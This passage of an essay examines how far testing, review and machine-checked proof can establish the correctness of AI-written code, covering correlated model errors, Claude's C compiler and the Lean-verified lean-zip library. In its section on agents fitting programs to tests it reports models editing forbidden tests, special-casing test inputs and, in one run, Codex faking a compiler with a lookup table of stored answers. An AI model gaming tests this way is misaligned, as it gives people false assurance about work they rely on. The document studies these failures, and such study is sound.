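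These studies concern answers to questions, but models also make the same mistakes in code. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. About 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%. This is what we would expect from the Eckhardt–Lee model if edge cases are the hard inputs.

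A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all five, the vote achieved only 24% of that gain. Asking the models for unconventional solutions hardly helped. No combination of models beat the best single model, so someone who could identify that model would have done better to use it alone.

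Most of the models in this experiment were small or fairly old. It's also unclear whether shared errors will become more or less common as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, but in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The weaker models often shared simple mistakes that the stronger ones avoided.

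### The 1986 experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with more capable models. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. Twenty-seven of those programs had no failures on a million inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469.

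At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Only 21 versions ever failed. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these versions, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these 121 pairs were written by different agents or in different programming languages.

The most common mistake was in a condition that requires the program to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

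Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to the specification, which even after correction was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

They consider the experiment strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful, because a majority of three versions failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single version. But voting is very effective against one unusually bad program, and the worst version here accounts for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single version would have been about 173. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed as a group, but most of these contained at least two flawless versions, which would outvote the third whatever it did. In the 7,000 groups with at least two faulty versions, voting removed every failure only 22% of the time, because it is much less effective against a mistake that most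 of the group shares.

The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students' had. Shape of Code points out that people in later experiments also did better than the 1986 students, so the difference may be due more to those students than to AI. The models' training data may also have included the specification or solutions to it.

### When models write the tests and the review

A model that writes a program often writes its tests too, and another model may then review both. Suppose a model treats splitting a bill as giving everyone the same rounded share. It writes the rounding version of the bill-splitter and a test that expects ten dollars split among three people to come to 333 cents each, and the program passes. A reviewing model that interprets the task the same way finds that the code and the test agree, and approves both. The app's owner now has a passed test and a favourable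 review, but both rest on the same misunderstanding as the program.

Knight and Leveson anticipated part of this problem in their reply, reasoning that if programmers are likely to make a particular mistake, the people who write the tests are likely to make it too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites evidence that this happens with models. In a 2025 study, language models wrote tests that mostly targeted the kinds of errors models make and missed many human ones. In another study, an agent revising electronic circuit designs accepted faulty work from the agent that wrote them. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one model marked another's answers to multiple-choice questions. The marker accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, and so overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

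This limits what extra reviewers can achieve. Suppose 100 functions are faulty and each reviewer catches 90% of the remaining faults. If reviewers miss faults independently, the first leaves 10 faulty functions and the second leaves 1. But suppose half of the faults come from misunderstandings that every reviewer shares, so no reviewer catches them, and each reviewer catches 90% of the others. Then the first reviewer leaves 55 faulty functions, the second leaves about 50, and adding more reviewers can't reduce the number below 50.

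Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its news was true. Asking a model to review its own code is somewhat more useful, because the model's output is partly random and a second attempt can catch a chance slip in the first. It's much less likely to catch a misunderstanding that recurs in every attempt.

AI review can therefore remove many faults and still be weak evidence that none remain. The Claude Code team has been undoing its changes at a falling rate, which suggests that its whole process, including AI review, catches many faults. But the mistakes that writer and reviewer share are the least likely to show up in that rate.

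### When agreement still counts

Disagreement is useful even if the versions aren't independent, because it proves that at least one of them is wrong. Comparing versions with correlated faults catches fewer errors, but the correlation doesn't cause false alarms. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Detecting the disagreement was enough because the crew could continue safely without the system.

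Agreement is good evidence against mistakes that the versions don't share. Two programs that go wrong for unrelated reasons are very unlikely to produce the same 241 results, although they could easily give the same yes-or-no answer. If two programs agree on a detailed output, either both are right or something led both to the same error. How much to trust the answer depends on how plausible a shared error is.

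Two programs are less likely to share a mistake when one of them is an established reference program with a different origin. Years of use will have exposed many of its mistakes, and those that remain are less likely to match a new program's. Engineers often test compilers this way, by comparing one compiler's output with another's. But with AI-written code, they also have to ask whether the model learned from the reference program's source code, because it may have learned the mistakes as well.

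A check can also work differently from the program. Adding up the shares of a bill will expose the rounding version no matter who wrote the check, because the addition doesn't depend on any view about how to calculate a share. Knight and Leveson suggested that software engineers should follow hardware designers, who look for ways that redundant parts could all fail together instead of relying on chance to make them fail differently. The designers then change the design to remove those ways or make them less likely.

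If the required failure rate isn't too low, people can measure how often the programs' agreed answers are wrong, without needing to know whether the programs fail independently. They need a sample of realistic inputs, with correct answers from a source other than the programs they are comparing. If two programs agree on 3,000 such inputs and are right every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of their agreed answers are wrong, however many faults they share.

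## Claude's C compiler: measuring the failure rate of AI-written code

Comparing a new compiler with an established one requires many test programs, which a computer can generate at random. John Regehr (2026), a computer scientist who specialises in testing compilers, used this method in March on a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude. Nobody understood this compiler the way Naur's group A understood theirs, so the case for relying on it had to rest mostly on how it performed.

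### How the agents made it

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Nicholas Carlini in February 2026, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler from scratch. The agents worked simultaneously on a shared codebase. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, changed the code, merged its changes with everyone else's and started again in a new session. The agents remembered nothing from earlier sessions, so they kept notes on their progress.

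After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model fees, they had a 100,000-line compiler. It could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, along with several other large programs. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests. The agents would work on whatever problem the tests defined, so the tests had to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem." Carlini collected existing test suites, watched for mistakes the agents made, and wrote new tests to expose them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

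Linux was harder to use as a test because compiling it is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini had GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the resulting system worked, the problem wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agents could narrow the search by giving more files back to GCC. So the agents judged their work by the test suites and, in part, by what GCC did.

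Carlini didn't regard the compiler as a replacement for an established one. It still needed GCC for a small part of Linux's start-up code on PCs, and repairs often broke something else. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports a trial from a few days after the release. The compiler compiled all 2,844 C files in the same version of Linux, but the compiled files wouldn't link into a working system. (Carlini's demonstration had used GCC's linker.) It also compiled SQLite, a widely used database program. The compiled program returned correct results for every query, but it took over two hours to finish a set of tasks that took about ten seconds when SQLite was compiled with GCC, even without optimisation.

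### Testing with random programs

A miscompilation occurs when the compiler silently produces a program that behaves differently from its source code. This is worse than slow output, which is easy to notice, because programmers will usually look for the mistake in their own code first. One way to find miscompilations is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs to find failures. When the program is a compiler, each input is a program too.

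Regehr's research group had produced two generators of such programs. Csmith doesn't compute the correct output of the programs it generates, so testers need a second compiler for comparison. YARPGen computes each program's correct output while generating the program.

Regehr became curious about Claude's compiler after seeing a public bug report on GitHub. The compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. Regehr then ran YARPGen in a loop. Whenever the compiler miscompiled a program, Regehr used another tool to shrink the program to a few lines that still caused the failure, and asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to repair the compiler.

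Several of the faults involved C's unsigned numbers, which can't be negative. Negating an unsigned 32-bit 8 wraps around to 4,294,967,288, but the compiler sometimes treated the result as −8. After 11 repairs, YARPGen and Csmith each ran overnight without exposing another miscompilation.

| Generator | State of the compiler | Miscompiled programs | Rough 95% interval for the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
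| Csmith | Before the 11 repairs | 14 of 101 | 8% to 22% |
| YARPGen | Before the 11 repairs | 5 of 101 | 2% to 11% |
| YARPGen | After the 11 repairs | 0 of about 200,000 | 0 to 0.0015% |
| Csmith | After the 11 repairs | 0 of about 200,000 | 0 to 0.0015% |

If the compiler's true miscompilation rate on Csmith's programs were 8%, it would miscompile 14 or more out of 101 only about one time in forty. If the rate were 22%, it would miscompile 14 or fewer about as rarely. For the clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of 3/200,000, or about one in 67,000. That is low, but large projects contain many files. If the compiler miscompiled files in Linux at that rate, it would have about a 4% chance of miscompiling at least one of the 2,844.

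The tests in the GitHub issue may have used an earlier version of the compiler than the one Codex repaired. Regehr doesn't say who ran them or on which version. They came before the 11 repairs, but Carlini had planned to let Claude keep changing the compiler after its release, so it may already have improved by the time Regehr started. Regehr found that it still miscompiled a lot of YARPGen's programs at that point, but gives no Csmith count from then. The figures therefore can't show how much of the improvement on Csmith's programs came from Codex's repairs.

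### Why the Csmith result counts for more

A held-out test is one that was not used to write or repair the program it tests. The clean Csmith run was a held-out test of the repairs, because all the failures Codex worked from came from YARPGen.

The last 200,000 YARPGen programs were new too, so they support a bound on the failure rate for programs of the kind YARPGen generates. But Regehr kept repairing the compiler until YARPGen stopped finding miscompilations, and that could have happened even if many faults remained. Suppose the compiler started with 200 faults, and YARPGen's programs could trigger only 11 of them. After Regehr repaired those 11, YARPGen would find no more miscompilations, but 189 faults would remain. Csmith generates different programs, so it would probably trigger some of those.

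Regehr had half expected Codex to make clumsy patches that led to chaos. The agents that wrote the compiler could also have fitted it so closely to their original tests that a modest number of repairs would not have made it work on other programs. The clean Csmith run is evidence against both.

The evidence would be stronger if the generators had less in common. Both come from the same research group and avoid programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. Csmith would also stop being a held-out test if somebody used the compiler's failures on Csmith programs to repair it further, and they would then need a third source of programs to judge those repairs.

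Philosophers of science have argued about a similar question since the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory gains more support by predicting new facts than by fitting facts its author already knew. John Stuart Mill disagreed, understandably, since the theory and the facts are the same in either case.

Mill's view seems right for someone who can assess a program directly. If they have a proof that the compiler handles unsigned numbers correctly, it doesn't matter which tests its author had seen. But someone who judges the compiler only by its test results needs to know why it passed. It could have passed known tests because it was correct or because its author had fitted it to them. Fitting is a much less plausible explanation when the author never saw the tests.

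### What the rates leave open

The operational profile of a C compiler consists mostly of programs that people and models write for a purpose, and its failure rate on those could be very different from its rate on random programs. The unrepaired compiler presumably had a failure rate below 14% on ordinary code, given that SQLite worked. The repaired one could still fail on ordinary code despite its clean runs, because ordinary code uses parts of C that the random program generators leave out.

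According to Intel's *Yet Another Random Program Generator*, the version of YARPGen that Regehr used targets optimisations of calculations on single values, while another version targets loops. Regehr had no doubt that the compiler contained more bugs outside the generators' range. This has happened with better compilers. Csmith once seemed to have run out of faults to find in GCC and in LLVM, another widely used compiler system, and other methods then found large numbers. (Csmith has even found faults in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, though only in parts that the proof didn't cover.)

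The generators also produce only valid programs, but the C standard requires compilers to report many kinds of invalid program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude's compiler on tests that included invalid programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of 46 basic tests but only 83.3% of a further 299. Nearly all of the roughly 50 failures in the larger set involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that gives three inputs to a function that takes two. Only 61 of the 299 tests were of this kind, so the compiler must have failed most of them.

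Zhao and colleagues trace this to the main test suite the agents had used, which checks that valid programs work and never that the compiler rejects invalid ones. They took 150 of their 299 tests from the same suite, so half of them weren't held-out tests for this compiler. Without those, its pass rate would be about 66%. (They put the compiler's length at 186,000 lines and say that a person supervised the work continuously, neither of which matches Carlini's account.)

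The clean runs show that the repairs made the tests pass, but not whether they were good in any other sense. When Regehr raised this question, the answer was "I don't know!", followed by "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." The repairs may therefore have damaged the design, as group B's proposed patches would have done in Naur's example.

The testing drew on Regehr's expertise. When Codex went badly wrong on one shortened program, Regehr noticed that the program itself had undefined behaviour and discarded the repair, which a less knowledgeable tester might have kept.

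### What experts found in the code

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, read some of the compiler's code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compares the compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and thinks several of its design choices suggest an effort to pass tests rather than to solve the general problem. One of Lattner's examples is its handling of system headers, the files that declare C's standard functions. The compiler apparently didn't read these properly and had what its tests needed written directly into it.

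Lattner concluded that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this. One of those bugs closely fits his conclusion. According to harshanu.space, users with new installations of two common versions of Linux found that the compiler couldn't compile the simple example in its own instructions because it didn't find two standard headers.

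The clean runs two weeks later suggest that Lattner was too pessimistic about other parts of the compiler. After only eleven repairs, it handled some 400,000 random programs that its authors had never seen. But the headers are a good reason to doubt that those results extend to everything else the compiler has to do. Someone who reads the code can notice that a part is too narrow even if no test exercises that part.

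Another experienced compiler writer spent a few hours reading the code and found it surprisingly well organised (Shape of Code, *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*). The writer also noticed, months before Zhao and colleagues published their figures, that the compiler failed to detect many kinds of invalid program. The code included an optimisation to avoid repeating the same calculation, but it had no effect on the few programs the writer tried. Tests that check only a program's results would miss this, because the results are the same with or without the optimisation.

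Regehr got some of the same kind of evidence from the bugs. Most were mistakes that someone might make by writing a C compiler without reading the standard carefully, and Regehr couldn't remember finding one like them in GCC. Most faults that random testing finds in established compilers are in elaborate optimisations, which Claude's compiler hardly attempts. If the agents misread the standard on unsigned numbers, they could easily have misread it on something the generators never produce.

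AI systems can also do this kind of reading. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Carlini and three colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) compares ways of finding logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. These bugs often don't cause a crash, so a fuzzer has no obvious sign of failure to look for. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of 21 known bugs by reviewing the source code, and none by fuzzing. When the researchers told it which rules the programs should follow, it found 20 by review and one by fuzzing.

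Some of the success in reviewing may have come from memory. Without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. Fuzzing also works much better on compilers than these results suggest, because testers can get the right answers from another compiler.

### What a pass is worth when the author can see the tests

Lattner's suspicion matters because passing is weaker evidence when the program was fitted to the tests, and Bayes' theorem shows how much weaker. Let *q* again be the prior probability that a program is correct, and *f* the probability that a faulty one passes. If correct programs always pass, a program that passes is correct with probability

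*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Suppose that *q*, the probability that a program is correct before testing, is 0.8. If *f*, the probability that a faulty program passes, is 0.2, passing raises the probability of correctness to 0.8/0.84, or about 0.95. If fitting the program to the tests raises *f* to 0.9, passing raises the probability of correctness only to 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82.

For 100 programs in the same example, 80 are correct and 20 are faulty. Tests that the author hasn't seen reject 16 of the faulty ones, so 84 programs pass, of which 80 are correct. If an agent instead adjusts the faulty programs until 18 of them pass, 98 programs pass, but still only 80 are correct.

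Held-out tests can restore most of the lost evidence. Suppose we run the 98 programs on new tests, and each faulty program again has a 0.2 chance of passing. On average, 3.6 of the 18 faulty programs pass, so about 96% of the programs that pass both sets are correct. This assumes that a faulty program's results on the two sets are independent, which won't be true if both sets omit the same cases. For example, a second set of tests with only valid C programs would have missed the same fault in Claude's compiler as the first.

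Letting an agent repair its failures can still be worthwhile. Suppose the agent correctly repairs 12 of the 16 programs that failed the unseen tests and merely fits the other 4 to the tests. All 100 programs then pass, and 92 are correct, 12 more than before. But a program that passes now has a 92% chance of being correct, compared with 95% if the author had discarded the failures.

### Agents that fit their programs to the tests

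How often agents do this depends heavily on the circumstances. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks in which at least one test contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and to stop and report any faulty tests. A model could pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counted as cheating.

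OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects with one altered test, but only 2.9% of the time on short programming-contest problems. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade this. Others used special-casing, which means writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer. For the bill-splitter, that could mean adding a line that returns 334, 333 and 333 when three people split ten dollars, and keeping the rounding version for everything else.

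Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on one set of contest problems. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped models from editing them, but didn't stop models from writing code that special-cased the tests. All of these cheating rates come from models more than a year old, on tasks that could be passed only by cheating, so they don't show how often current models cheat on tasks they can solve.

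Zhao and colleagues used 30 tasks that agents could complete honestly, from small text-processing tools to an operating system. The agents could run their programs on visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran held-out tests that combined the same features. In one run, Codex was supposed to write a C compiler. It used GCC to find out what each visible test program should print and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

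Earlier in that run, the agent had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run was designed to keep the version that did best on the visible tests, so it kept the table. A person who saw only the visible results would have made the same choice.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its table-joining code had added. The gap between visible and held-out results tended to be smaller for stronger models and larger for longer programs. Where it was worst, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' own solution.

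Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap. It means the visible results overstated how well the programs worked, but not all of it comes from fitting code to the visible tests. Combining features is harder than handling them one at a time, so an agent that didn't fit its code to the visible tests would probably do worse on the held-out tests too. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

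### Wrong solutions that pass hidden tests

Agents can also write wrong programs that pass tests the agents haven't seen. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from Python projects, such as bugs that users reported. An agent proposes a change to the code, called a patch, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined three AI tools' patches that had passed the benchmark. SWE-bench runs only some of each project's tests, and when the researchers ran them all, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also generated new tests to compare the patches with the developers' solutions, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so the researchers inspected a sample by hand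 and estimated that about 11% of the passing patches were incorrect.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests by having a language model write subtly wrong patches that passed them, and then write new tests to catch those patches. One problem required a program to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed. Across the 30 leading agents, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

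The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which lets us estimate *f* for real software. If the stronger tests classified every patch correctly, 37.8% of the agent's patches were wrong, and 16.6% were wrong but had passed the original tests. A wrong patch therefore had about a 44% chance of passing the original tests, more than twice the 20% in the example, even though the agent couldn't see the tests. Passing them raised the probability that a patch was correct from 62% to 79%. The true probability may be somewhat higher than 79%, because the stronger tests could have rejected some valid patches that differed from the developers' own, although Yu and colleagues tried to remove overly specific tests.

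## lean-zip: AI-written code with a machine-checked proof

The stronger SWE-bench tests caught wrong patches that the original tests had missed, and a third set would presumably catch more. A proof can cover every case at once, as the short one for `split` did. But until recently, proving a realistic program correct took too much work for almost any project. The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the kernel, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026).

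AI models can now do much of this work. Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs. In February 2026, its chief architect, de Moura, reported in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had used Claude to convert zlib to Lean. Zlib is a very widely used data compression library.

Claude wrote the lean-zip library with little human guidance and no special tools. It first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib's compression format, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about that version. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it behaves the same way, was still unfinished in February.

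### The theorem and how the proof works

The main theorem is that

decompress(compress(*d*, *level*)) = *d*

for every compression level and every sequence of bytes *d* shorter than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes). In words, anyone who compresses such data and then decompresses the result gets back exactly what they started with. There are roughly 2 to the power of 8.6 billion such sequences, so testers could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

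The size limit comes from the way Claude wrote the proof. To prove things about a function in Lean, an author normally has to show that the function always finishes. One way is to give it "fuel", a number that goes down by one at each step, and have it stop with an error at zero. For files below the limit, the function is sure to finish before the fuel runs out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. lean-zip may also work on larger files, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

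Zlib's compression method, DEFLATE, shrinks data in two ways. It replaces repetitions with references, so the second word of "banana banana" becomes an instruction to go back seven characters and copy six. It also gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. The decompressor has to undo both while reading a stream of bits with no markers between codes.

*Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of notes that appears to come from the project, describes how to build such a proof in stages. The author first proves that when the decompressor reads a given number of bits, the bits that come later make no difference. This helps to prove the same for reading a single code, then a table of codes, then a whole block of data. The author can then prove, separately for each compression method, that the decompressor recovers the data. The methods range from level 0, which stores the data uncompressed,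 to the levels that fit the codes to the data. To prove the final theorem, the author only has to consider which method each level uses.

### Why nobody has to trust the prover

It's often much easier to check an answer than to find it. Working out which two whole numbers multiply to make 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right without knowing who suggested it. Lean proofs can also be checked without knowing who wrote them. Lean expands the proof into a long chain of small steps, and a program of a few thousand lines, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from Lean's rules. If Claude misunderstood compression or tried to deceive people about it, its proof would contain a step that doesn't follow, and the kernel should reject it.

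The author's honesty and understanding therefore matter much less than for ordinary code. It also doesn't matter whether Claude's explanations of its work were faithful, because the kernel doesn't use them.

People still have to check that the proof is complete. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will continue as if the proof were there. An author can also assume something false. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a command that lists everything a theorem assumes, which should normally be no more than three standard axioms. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. The person who wants the proof writes the theorem's statement separately, and comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The manual counts any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed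 as malicious, its category for proofs that may be written to mislead the user.

Even then, the user has to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, that the kernel and comparator work, and that the statement means what its author intended. The kernel and comparator are part of the trusted base, the software and hardware that the user has to trust because the proof doesn't cover them. The compiler that produced the kernel is also part of it, and could in principle contain an alteration like Thompson's.

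In July 2026, the kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers, published by Ramana Kumar. The proof exploited a kernel bug that let a malicious author prove any false statement, even under comparator. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the proof also passed Nanoda, an independently written checker that didn't have the same bug. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar had shown that a proof could exploit the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in Nanoda at the same time.

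Defending against an attacker is a harder problem than the one Knight and Leveson studied. If two checkers have unrelated bugs, an honest mistake is very unlikely to slip past both, but an attacker can look for a bug in each and combine them. AI has made that search easier. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that a week before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, security researchers using GPT-5.6 got Lean to accept a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a text-handling function outside the kernel.

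Lean's developers pushed a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report, according to the account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Other people have written many more checkers. In November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena was running more than 30, some of them variants of one another, on a shared set of proofs. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the set.

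None of this suggests that lean-zip's proof is invalid. Kumar had to build a proof specifically to exploit the bug, and a sincere attempt to prove something about compression would be unlikely to do so by accident. Anyone worried can check lean-zip's proof with the repaired kernel or with several other checkers.

### What the round trip leaves out

The main theorem would also be true of this "compressor":

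```python
def compress(data, level):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data
```

It never loses anything, and its proof takes one line and needs no size limit. But it doesn't compress.

The theorem by itself shows only that the decompressor reverses the compressor, so even a program that does shrink files could satisfy it and still have a subtler fault. Suppose Claude had misread the DEFLATE standard and swapped the same two codes in both halves of the program. Every file would still be restored correctly, but no other program could open the compressed files.

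Further theorems are needed to connect the program to the real file format. The proof notes describe a second decoder, slow but simple, that reads a list of bits in the order the standard specifies. For each block, it reads one bit that marks whether the block is the last, two bits that give its type, and then the contents. Other theorems describe the compressor's output bit by bit, including up to seven bits of padding at the end, and connect that output to this decoder.

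The compressor that changes nothing would fail here. If a text file starts with "banana", the simple decoder would take the first three bits of the letter *b* to mean that more blocks follow and that this one uses DEFLATE's fixed set of codes. It would then decode the rest into nonsense or stop with an error.

The simple decoder itself could still misrepresent the standard. Nobody can prove that it doesn't, because the standard is a document in English, but people can read the two side by side and run tests. De Moura writes that passing zlib's test suite confirmed that lean-zip behaves equivalently, which is more than a finite set of tests can show. Still, the tests complement the theorems. A swapped code would ruin a large share of ordinary files, so a few files from other programs would probably expose it. The theorems cover the rare combinations that such tests miss.

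People had done this by hand before. Senjak (2018) translated the DEFLATE standard into the proof language Coq, tested the translation thoroughly, and proved that a compressor and decompressor were inverses, apparently for the first time. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes cases that the standard doesn't settle. Even a perfect translation couldn't determine what a correct program should do in those cases.

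The theorems de Moura reports also don't limit the compressed file's size, the program's running time or its memory use. Somebody who wants to use lean-zip for backups would have to measure these.

### A hundred million attempts to break it

In April 2026 a blogger had a Claude agent look for security faults in lean-zip. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, the blogger first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up early because the code was supposed to be correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, 105,823,818 runs in total, to look for crashes and for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for its data. Attackers often use memory errors to take over a computer.

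The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, and it does the addition in 64-bit arithmetic. If *n* is the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and may copy far more than that into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it listed the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes.

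The other fault was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. The code used the size recorded in a file without checking it. When the recorded size in a tiny file was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the file's real size.

The fuzzing is good evidence that lean-zip's own code is free of memory errors, but weaker evidence that the proofs are valuable. Lean is designed to prevent most memory errors in any program, with or without theorems, and the archive reader's own code had no memory errors either. The main theorem instead rules out files coming back with the wrong contents. The number of runs also can't be converted into a failure rate, because fuzzers steer towards unusual inputs and don't sample the files people actually compress.

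Some readers on Hacker News thought the blog post's title was unfair because it suggested a flaw in the proof, when the main fault was in the runtime. Others replied that a supposedly verified tool had turned out to have bugs. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement shows that calling a whole program "verified" can mislead people when the proof covers only part of it.

An older study compares proved and unproved code more directly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers from 11 teams on random programs generated by Csmith and reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose optimiser has a machine-checked proof. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which does most of the optimising, though it found bugs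 in that stage of every other compiler.

Six of the faults that Csmith did find in CompCert were in the front end, which reads the source code and which nobody had proved. One of them affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and should give 1, but the compiled program gave 0. In another case, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits that a PowerPC processor allows for it. The proof hadn't ruled this out because CompCert's formal description of the processor omitted the limit. (The next program in the chain, the assembler, rejected the instruction.)

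This is stronger evidence for the value of proof than the fuzzing of lean-zip, because Csmith tests for wrong results and had found many in compilers without proofs. Part of the difference may be that CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, and so has fewer chances to get one wrong. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover some of the code where Csmith had found faults.

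### Fetzer's argument

A fault in the runtime beneath a proved program is the kind of problem the philosopher James Fetzer raised in his 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea". Earlier critics had doubted program proofs because no community of mathematicians would ever read them, but Fetzer's objection applies even to a flawless proof. He was arguing against computer scientists such as C. A. R. Hoare, who had written in 1969 that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone.

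Fetzer pointed out that a proof establishes only what follows from its premises. If the premises describe an abstract machine, they can be true by definition, because the designer can simply stipulate that a certain instruction adds two numbers. A physical computer doesn't add because somebody defined it that way. Whether it adds correctly depends on its circuits, and people can find that out only by observation, which never gives certainty. For lean-zip, the argument looks like this:

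1. On any machine that follows certain rules, the program returns the original data.
2. This computer follows those rules.
3. So the program will return the original data on this computer.

The kernel has checked only the first step. The conclusion also depends on the second, which is an empirical claim. Similarly, arithmetic guarantees that two and two make four, but two litres of water mixed with two litres of alcohol make slightly less than four litres.

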